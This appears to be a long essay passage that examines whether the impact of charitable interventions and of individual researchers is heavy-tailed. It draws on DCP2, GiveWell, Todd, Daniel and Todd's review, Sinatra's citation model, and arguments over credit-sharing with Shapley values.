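
The DCP2 estimates are all positive, but programmes can also do harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that most of the reasons for expecting a few enormous successes are also reasons for expecting a few enormous failures. For example, someone who takes on an important project might displace a more competent person who would otherwise have done it. The harm would then be as large as the good that a success would have done, though it may be less likely.

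They conclude that donors should judge a class of interventions by its worst members as well as its best. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had suggested that the value of a class can be approximated by that of its best member. But if 99 programmes each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the class does more harm than good. A heavy tail of harm would also mean that stopping a disastrous project could be among the best things a donor can do.

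The best evidence comes from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, which has compared the costs and benefits of about 370 American social programmes. In Todd's analysis, about 70 of them (19 per cent) left people worse off. The harmful programmes had a mean benefit-cost ratio of −8 and a median of −0.8, so a few caused most of the harm. The other programmes had a mean of 22 and a median of 5. If all the programmes received equal funding, the harm would cancel about 9 per cent of the benefit.

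These data show a harmful tail, but it is much smaller than the beneficial one. It could be larger among programmes that nobody has evaluated, since researchers tend to test the ones they think are promising. The argument that multiplying many factors produces a heavy tail applies to harm only if at least one factor can be negative.

### Looking back and looking forward

Todd collected similar data from other fields and compared the average of the top 2.5 per cent of interventions with the median and the mean:

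| Data set | Interventions | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2, health in poor countries | 107 | 52 | 11 |
| Third edition of the same report | 93 | 38 | 10 |
| British public health | about 200 | 120 | 15 |
| Washington State, beneficial programmes only | about 300 | 68 | 16 |
| Education in poorer countries | 41 | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | about 20 | 18 | 8 |

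He summarizes the last column as roughly 8 to 20 times the mean. Both ends of that range come from the smallest data sets, where the "top 2.5 per cent" is a single intervention. The larger sets give 10 to 16. Narrower fields tend to show less spread. Among the beneficial criminal justice programmes in the Washington data, the top 2.5 per cent had about three times the mean benefit-cost ratio, and in a British collection of school interventions the top was 2.2 times the mean.

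All these figures are ex post, meaning they describe results after the fact. A donor needs the ex ante value, which is what one can expect before the result is known. Todd gives the example of a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. After the draw, one ticket is worth a fortune and the rest nothing, but they all had the same expected value when people bought them. Some of the spread between interventions may likewise come from chance.

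The estimates also contain errors. An intervention at the top of a list is likely to be there partly because errors raised its estimate, so it will usually look worse when someone measures it again, an effect called regression to the mean. Todd quotes Vivalt's finding that a new study of a development programme typically differs from the average of earlier ones by almost 100 per cent of the predicted effect.

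DCP2 estimated that deworming averts 333 DALYs per $1,000, or one DALY per $3, which made it one of the most cost-effective interventions in the report. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011), found major mistakes, which the people who made the estimate confirmed. Nearly all the benefit came from one symptom of one disease, and the calculation treated that symptom as about 20 times as severe as experts believed it to be. GiveWell's corrected figures ranged from $77 per DALY in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

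The estimate for bednets has also fallen. Todd takes GiveWell's 2022 figure of just under $5,000 per life saved and counts a life as 30 DALYs. This gives 6 DALYs per $1,000, one-fifteenth of the DCP2 estimate. GiveWell (2021) has since updated its figure to $5,500 per life, an average over grants from 2022 to 2024, so the fall is now about 16-fold. Todd thinks the estimate fell partly because donors had already used up some of the best opportunities, but mostly because of regression to the mean. GiveWell still recommends bednets, so the ranking has partly held.

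Todd guesses that, looking forward, the top 2.5 per cent of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and he thinks the lower end is more likely. Including research and political campaigning, which are harder to measure, might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, but he bases this on his impression of rough estimates.

Experts have given a higher figure. For the 2020 paper *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed specialists in global poverty. The median expert thought the best charity was 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. Giving Multiplier, a site that matches donations, now offers donors a charity that "experts say can 100x your impact". But as Todd notes, the survey question was about the single best charity and did not specify whether "average" meant the mean or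 the median. Many experts may also have been thinking of past results. Their answer is therefore compatible with a much smaller gain for a donor choosing today.

### How much to discount an estimate

How much to discount a high estimate depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose first that the true values are lognormal and that the errors in their logarithms are normal and independent of the true values. Let r be the fraction of the variance in the log estimates that comes from differences in true value. If an option's estimate is M times the median, its log estimate is ln M above the median log estimate, and on average a fraction r of that gap reflects a real difference. The option is therefore typically worth M^r times the median.

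We compare the option with a random pick by their expected values. Let V be the variance of the natural logarithms of the estimates. Given an option's estimate, the logarithm of its true value still has a variance of r(1−r)V, so its expected value is M^r × e^(r(1−r)V/2) times the median. A random pick has an expected value of e^(rV/2) times the median. The ratio of the first to the second is M^r × e^(−r²V/2). The table shows this ratio for an option estimated at 50 times the median, about the average for DCP2's top 2.5 per cent, using the σ of 1.7 that best fits DCP2's mean and top share.

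| Real fraction of the variance, r | Typical true value, in medians | Expected value compared with a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12 times |
| 0.81 | 24 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.4 times |
| 0 (a lottery) | 1 | the same |

An r of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between the log estimates and the truth. Greg Lewis, a researcher Todd cites, used a different method with a correlation of 0.9 and also found that the top interventions lose about half their apparent value. For a correlation of 0.5, Todd used Lewis's method and got a 50-fold reduction, while the formula gives 19-fold.

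Todd's range of 3 to 10 times the mean requires an r between about 0.3 and 0.9. If DCP2's median of 5 is right, re-examination cut the estimate for bednets from 18 times the median to about 1.2 times, and for deworming from 67 times to at most 2.6 times, which implies an r below 0.25. Two cases from the top of the list are weak evidence, and nobody has examined the median intervention as thoroughly, so its estimate might fall too. Still, the two cases are a reason to take the lower end of Todd's range more seriously than the upper end.

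If the true values follow a Pareto distribution, the discount works differently. The density of y, the natural logarithm of the true value, is then proportional to e^(−αy). Suppose the log estimate is z and its error is normal with standard deviation s. The probability of each y given z is proportional to

e^(−αy) × e^(−(z−y)²/(2s²)).

Completing the square shows that, far above the minimum, this is a normal distribution centred on z − αs². The typical true value is therefore the estimate times e^(−αs²). With α = 1.11 and s = 1, this factor is 0.33 for every estimate far out in the tail. If such errors had made a true α of 1.8 look like 1.11, as in the simulations, the factor would be 0.17.

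With errors of the same size and DCP2's measured spread, r is about 0.8 under the lognormal. An option estimated at 50 times the median is then typically worth 23 times the median, compared with 16 times under the Pareto with α = 1.11. An option estimated at 5,000 times the median is typically worth about 900 times the median under the lognormal and 1,650 times under the Pareto. The proportional correction grows with the estimate under the lognormal but stays constant under the Pareto, so someone who believes in a Pareto tail has much more reason to act on an extremely high estimate.

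Discounting can also change how the options rank. Under the lognormal, an option estimated at 50 times the median with an r of 0.3 is typically worth about 3 times the median, while one estimated at 20 times with an r of 0.8 is worth 11 times. A donor who picks the highest estimate will tend to pick options with poor evidence.

### GiveWell's current estimates

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and does not base its recommendations on them alone. It compares programmes with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants did about 16 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. The benchmark originally came from the cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly, but new research has led GiveWell to rate that programme three to four times as highly as before. Its average grant is therefore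 about four or five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme.

The best opportunities also run out as donors fund them. Cotton-Barratt's example is mass vaccination, which was probably the best buy in global health until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. GiveWell can lower its minimum standard when it expects more money, and lowered it from 8 times the benchmark in November 2025 to 6 times in May 2026. It directed $427 million in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026). In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, or $1.5 billion a year. With that much to spend, GiveWell has to look well beyond the few best programmes.

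## Differences between people, especially researchers

Effective altruists make a similar argument about people. If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, an organisation should spend heavily on finding them, and a person choosing a career should look hard for the field that suits them best. The evidence starts with counts of scientific papers.

### Papers and citations

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–16. According to *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile 1977), he found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one paper, and that about 60 per cent of authors had only one. The 60 per cent follows from the 1/n² pattern, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.645, and 1/1.645 is about 61 per cent.

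The exponent of 2 in Lotka's law is a density exponent, meaning that the number of authors with exactly n papers falls roughly as 1/n². The number with at least n papers therefore falls roughly as 1/n, so the tail exponent α is about 1 and the mean is infinite. Nobody can write an unlimited number of papers, so the law must fail for the most prolific authors.

*Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) refits Lotka's data with a power law multiplied by e^(−0.0173n), where n is an author's number of papers. This factor hardly matters for authors with a few papers, but it divides the expected number of authors with 100 papers by almost 6, and the number with 346, the highest count in the data, by about 400. The new curve fits much better than a pure power law and has a finite mean of about 3.3 papers. Smolinsky warns that even small differences are statistically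 significant in such a large sample. For both curves, the largest gap from the data is at one paper, not in the tail.

Citations per paper are also very uneven, but researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution. Clauset and colleagues found both a power law and a lognormal plausible. Max Daniel's reading list, *Collection of existing material on ‘impact being heavy-tailed’*, describes two later studies. In 2012, Golosovsky and Solomon claimed to have settled the question in favour of a power law with an even heavier extreme tail. In 2014, Brzezinski used a larger data set and found that a pure power law was the single best fit only in physics and astronomy. In every other field, either several heavy-tailed distributions fitted about equally well or the data ruled out the power law.

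### Shockley's eight abilities

In 1957 William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why researchers differ so much. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he collected publication and patent figures from laboratories and university departments and found that they were lognormally distributed. He suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants.

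*How to publish* gives his formula as a product of the researcher's ability at each task:

P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈.

Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight tasks will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), while a researcher who never submits anything will publish nothing, however good their ideas are.

How unequal researchers are when their abilities multiply depends on how much each ability varies and whether the abilities are correlated. If one standard deviation in each ability multiplies output by 1.4 and the abilities are independent, the top 1 per cent of researchers write about 8 per cent of the papers. If each pair of abilities instead has a correlation of 0.2, the top 1 per cent write about 20 per cent. But if one standard deviation multiplies output by only 1.1 and the abilities are independent, the top 1 per cent write 2 per cent.

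Shockley thought laboratories should exploit the fact that researchers' pay varied much less than their output. The best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average but produced about ten times as much. His argument assumes that the number of papers is a good measure of value, and that the differences in output come from the researchers themselves. Output could be just as uneven among people of similar ability if early success brings grants and collaborators that lead to further success, a process called cumulative advantage.

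### Daniel and Todd's review

The most detailed treatment by effective altruists is Daniel and Todd's 2021 review, *How much does performance differ between people?* They drew on research about science, income, startups, entertainment and ordinary jobs, and compared the top performers' share of the total. They called it a "shallow literature review" and warned that they had not checked every number carefully.

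| Measure of performance | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity, by company, in startups funded by Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 68% | 46% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 24% | 4.0% |
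| Output in "medium-complexity" jobs, such as cook | 31% | 3.7% |
| Output in "low-complexity" jobs, such as mail carrier | 27% | 3.0% |

The figures in the last two rows seem to be twice as high as they should be. For medium-complexity jobs, the review fits a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 32 per cent of the mean. In its tables, the one-in-10,000 worker is at 2.2 times the median, so the top 1 per cent can't average 3.7 times the mean. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of c times the mean, the top 1 per cent hold a share of 0.01 + 0.027c. This gives about 1.8 per cent for cooks and 1.5 per cent for mail carriers.

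Daniel and Todd compared the 3.7 per cent for cooks with the 4.0 per cent for scientists' papers to show that a "heavy-tailed" distribution can be close to a normal one. The corrected figures make this a poor example, but Daniel and Todd are right that the label is not very informative. A lognormal distribution with σ = 0.1 is mathematically heavy-tailed, yet its top 1 per cent hold only 1.3 per cent of the total, less than the top cooks' share. They advise readers to ask how much the top performers account for instead of whether the tail is heavy.

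How much people appear to differ also depends on who is in the sample. The career figures for scientists cover people who published regularly for decades and leave out the many who write a paper or two and then quit research. Daniel and Todd noticed that more select groups tend to have heavier tails, as with American billionaires compared with all Americans, but they did not know how general this pattern was.

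### Separating luck from ability

All these figures were measured after the fact, but an employer needs to know how much of the spread was predictable. The best evidence Daniel and Todd found on this was a 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which used more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Sinatra's team kept the 2,887 physicists who had published at least ten papers over at least 20 years, with no gap longer than five years, and counted the citations each paper had ten years after publication.

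They modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is constant throughout a physicist's career and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. A physicist's total citations therefore depend on Q, the luck of each paper and the number of papers, N. They assumed that Q, p and N were all lognormal. The variances in the table below follow from the percentiles in Daniel and Todd's review.

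| Part of the model | 99th percentile, in medians | Variance of the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper, p | 9.4 | 0.93 |
| Number of papers, N | 3.8 | 0.33 |
| Stable factor, Q | 2.9 | 0.21 |

For a single paper, luck accounts for 0.93 of a total variance of 1.14, or about 82 per cent. Luck matters less for the average of many papers. After about seven papers, luck and Q contribute equally to differences in average citations. After 28 papers, the median number in the model, Q accounts for about four-fifths of those differences.

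The team rejected a simpler model in which all physicists had the same Q, so luck alone cannot explain the differences. Daniel and Todd call Q ability, but it would also be high for someone who worked in a popular field or at a famous university. Liu and colleagues later found that a scientist's most-cited papers tend to come close together, in "hot streaks", which should not happen if Q is constant and each paper's luck is independent.

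In Daniel and Todd's figures, the number of papers varies more than Q does and affects total citations just as directly. This seems to contradict their conclusion that total citations vary mainly because of Q.

The model also shows that the predictable differences are smaller than the measured ones. The top 1 per cent of physicists by total citations received 7.2 per cent of all citations. If an employer knew everyone's Q exactly but nothing about how much they would write, the top 1 per cent by Q would be expected to receive 3.1 per cent. Knowing N as well would raise this to about 6 per cent. Daniel and Todd say that scientific achievement is heavy-tailed ex ante, which is true in the mathematical sense, but someone who has read about startups might take that to mean much larger differences.

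Employers have to estimate Q. Estimates from the first six years of a physicist's publications predicted Nobel Prizes better than total citations did, and the number of papers predicted them barely better than chance. However, the method needs ten years of citations for each paper, so this estimate is only available 16 years into a career. Even with 20 papers, the model's forecast of a citation index was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40 per cent of physicists with over 70 papers.

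Daniel and Todd cite a study by Agarwal and Gaulé, who found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 4.5 per cent more citations later. The maximum score is 42, so a perfect score predicts about six times as many citations as a score of zero. The link was almost as strong when they compared contestants from the same year who took their doctorates at the same university. This is good evidence that some of the difference between researchers is predictable, at least among people who were already exceptional at school.

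Psychologists' estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and performance in ordinary jobs range from 0.22 to 0.65. Ability would explain 5 per cent of the variance in performance at the lowest estimate and 42 per cent at the highest.

### Advice on careers and hiring

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* draws practical advice from the review. Someone considering a field like scientific research, where output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, may gain a lot by switching to a path that suits them slightly better. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make their expected output "several times higher". Employers in such fields should invest heavily in advertising jobs and selecting candidates, while selection matters less in other fields.

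The review's figures support a weaker version of the career advice. In the physicists' career citations, the 90th percentile is 1.5 times the 80th, and the 95th is twice the 80th. For Q alone, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4. Even for weeks on the bestseller list, where the tail is much heavier, the 95th percentile is only about three times the 80th. A gain of 20 to 100 per cent is worth having, but it may not outweigh a strong preference for another career.

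80,000 Hours suggests guessing that the tail is heavy when in doubt, because a mixture of a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. This is correct, but the size of the mixture's tail depends on how likely the heavy-tailed distribution is. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the top 1 per cent of candidates will produce 46 per cent of the output, as with the bestsellers, and otherwise they will produce 2 per cent. Their expected share is then about 6 per cent.

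Careful selection also requires performance to be predictable, as it would be if output were the product of many abilities that an employer could measure. If most of the spread in output came from luck, as in Todd's lottery, the employer would gain little from selecting carefully.

### Winner-takes-most markets

Differences in success can also exaggerate differences in the quality of the work. Readers of Daniel and Todd's post objected to their example of authors, where the top 1 per cent stay on the bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median. An author who sells 25 times as many books as a rival may be only slightly better, or have a slightly better marketing team. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so a publisher should look for the best author available, but a landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper. Citations work similarly, because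 researchers tend to cite the paper everyone else cites.

One reader replied to the textbook example that heavy tails come not only from winner-takes-most markets but also from abilities that multiply together and from work that many people can use at no extra cost. This is a fair answer to the claim that the differences are an illusion, but it doesn't establish how much more a funder should pay for the best scientist. Another reader doubted that 1,000 extra citations would justify spending correspondingly more, since the next-best scientist's work is probably almost as good. If a rival would have made the same discovery six months later, funding the winner brought it forward by only six months, regardless of how many citations the winner received.

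Psychologists have had a related dispute about jobs in general. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in 2012 that individual performance usually follows a power law rather than a normal distribution. Beck and colleagues showed in 2014 that the shape of the distribution depends on how performance is measured. The average time call-centre workers spend on a call is not heavy-tailed, and neither are the points basketball players score per minute. Total points would be more uneven, because coaches give good players more time on court.

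In 2016, Aguinis and colleagues analysed 229 data sets covering about 625,000 people in research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales and manufacturing. Daniel and Todd gave this literature little weight. They thought its broad conclusion, that the distribution depends on the job, was obvious, and they doubted the statistical methods behind the more specific claims.

### Whose impact is it?

A different objection is that it makes little sense to credit impact to individuals. Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, gives the example of the polio vaccine. The inventors' work saved lives only because other people made the vaccine, distributed it and persuaded the public to accept it. Parents, teachers and colleagues had also made the inventors' work possible. If all these people share the credit, Weiler argues, no one is likely to have orders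 of magnitude more impact than everyone else.

Weiler also worried that the belief may lead people to look down on nursing, teaching and voting, or to break ordinary moral rules for the sake of a big opportunity. People can also go from thinking that some actions matter more to thinking that some people matter more. At one event, Weiler overheard someone tell another person, "You're probably worth the same as three average EAs".

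Jeff Kaufman replied with an example in which two people have jobs that do neither good nor harm, but one gives $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities and the other gives $1,000. He suggested that the first does 100 times as much good. Weiler agreed, other things being equal, and accepted that this contradicted the essay's conclusion. The example shows that large differences are possible, but they come from income, which everyone knows is unequal, so it isn't evidence of how much researchers differ.

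Cotton-Barratt accepted that sharing credit would flatten the distribution but thought large differences would remain. He considered the gap between ex post and ex ante impact a better reason for doubt. He also pointed out that the harmful effects of a belief do not show that it is false. He guessed that, among people who try to do some good through their work, the 99.99th percentile of ex post impact is 100 to 10,000 times the 50th, but stressed how uncertain this was.

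Within two weeks Weiler had partly changed position. The essay was originally titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". In an appendix, Weiler now accepts that counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with not taking it, follows a power law in some decisions. Weiler still thinks this measure undervalues supporting work and collective projects, and suggests that a method of sharing credit such as the Shapley value might give different results.

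In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) explain the Shapley value with an example of two farmers who can lift a rock together but not alone. If they arrive one after the other, the first adds nothing and the second seems to do everything. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over all possible orders of arrival, so each farmer gets half the credit.

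Sharing credit this way does not always make people more equal. Suppose a vaccine needs one inventor and one distributor, and 100 people could do the distributing. If the 101 people arrive in random order, the inventor's arrival makes the difference unless the inventor comes first, so the inventor gets 100/101 of the credit. If the vaccine instead needs all 100 distributors, everyone gets 1/101. Weiler's argument therefore depends on how easily others could replace each contributor. It is strong for a mass campaign but weaker for a discovery only a few people could have made.

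### Benefits that come in lumps

Côté and Steuwer also use the farmers to criticize effective altruism on another point. Charity evaluators usually estimate what the next dollar will do from what earlier dollars did. This works for bednets, because each net protects a few more people. But a farmer who reasoned this way would see that one worker could not move the rock, conclude that adding a second would not help, and never clear the field.

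Their main real-world example is harmful social customs. In a community where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital cutting, a family that abandons the practice alone harms its daughter's marriage prospects. As more families stop, stopping does less harm to those prospects, until at some point everyone else is better off stopping too. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A campaign against such a custom can look worthless for years before it succeeds.

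An expected-value calculation can sometimes account for a threshold. Suppose a campaign needs 1,000 families to succeed, and a family thinks that anywhere from 0 to 1,999 others are equally likely to join. The chance that exactly 999 others join, making this family's participation decisive, is 1 in 2,000. The campaign has about an even chance of success and an average of about 1,000 participants, so the family's expected contribution equals the average benefit per participant. But if everyone knows that only about 100 families have joined and few others are interested, one more family will almost certainly make no difference, though a plan to recruit 900 together could make the campaign succeed.

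Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value could in principle measure such contributions, but that evaluators never have enough information to calculate it for aid programmes. They agree that some charities do far more good than others. But they argue that the standard method favours charities whose benefits grow steadily, and that the best available methods can't rank charities as finely as donors would like.
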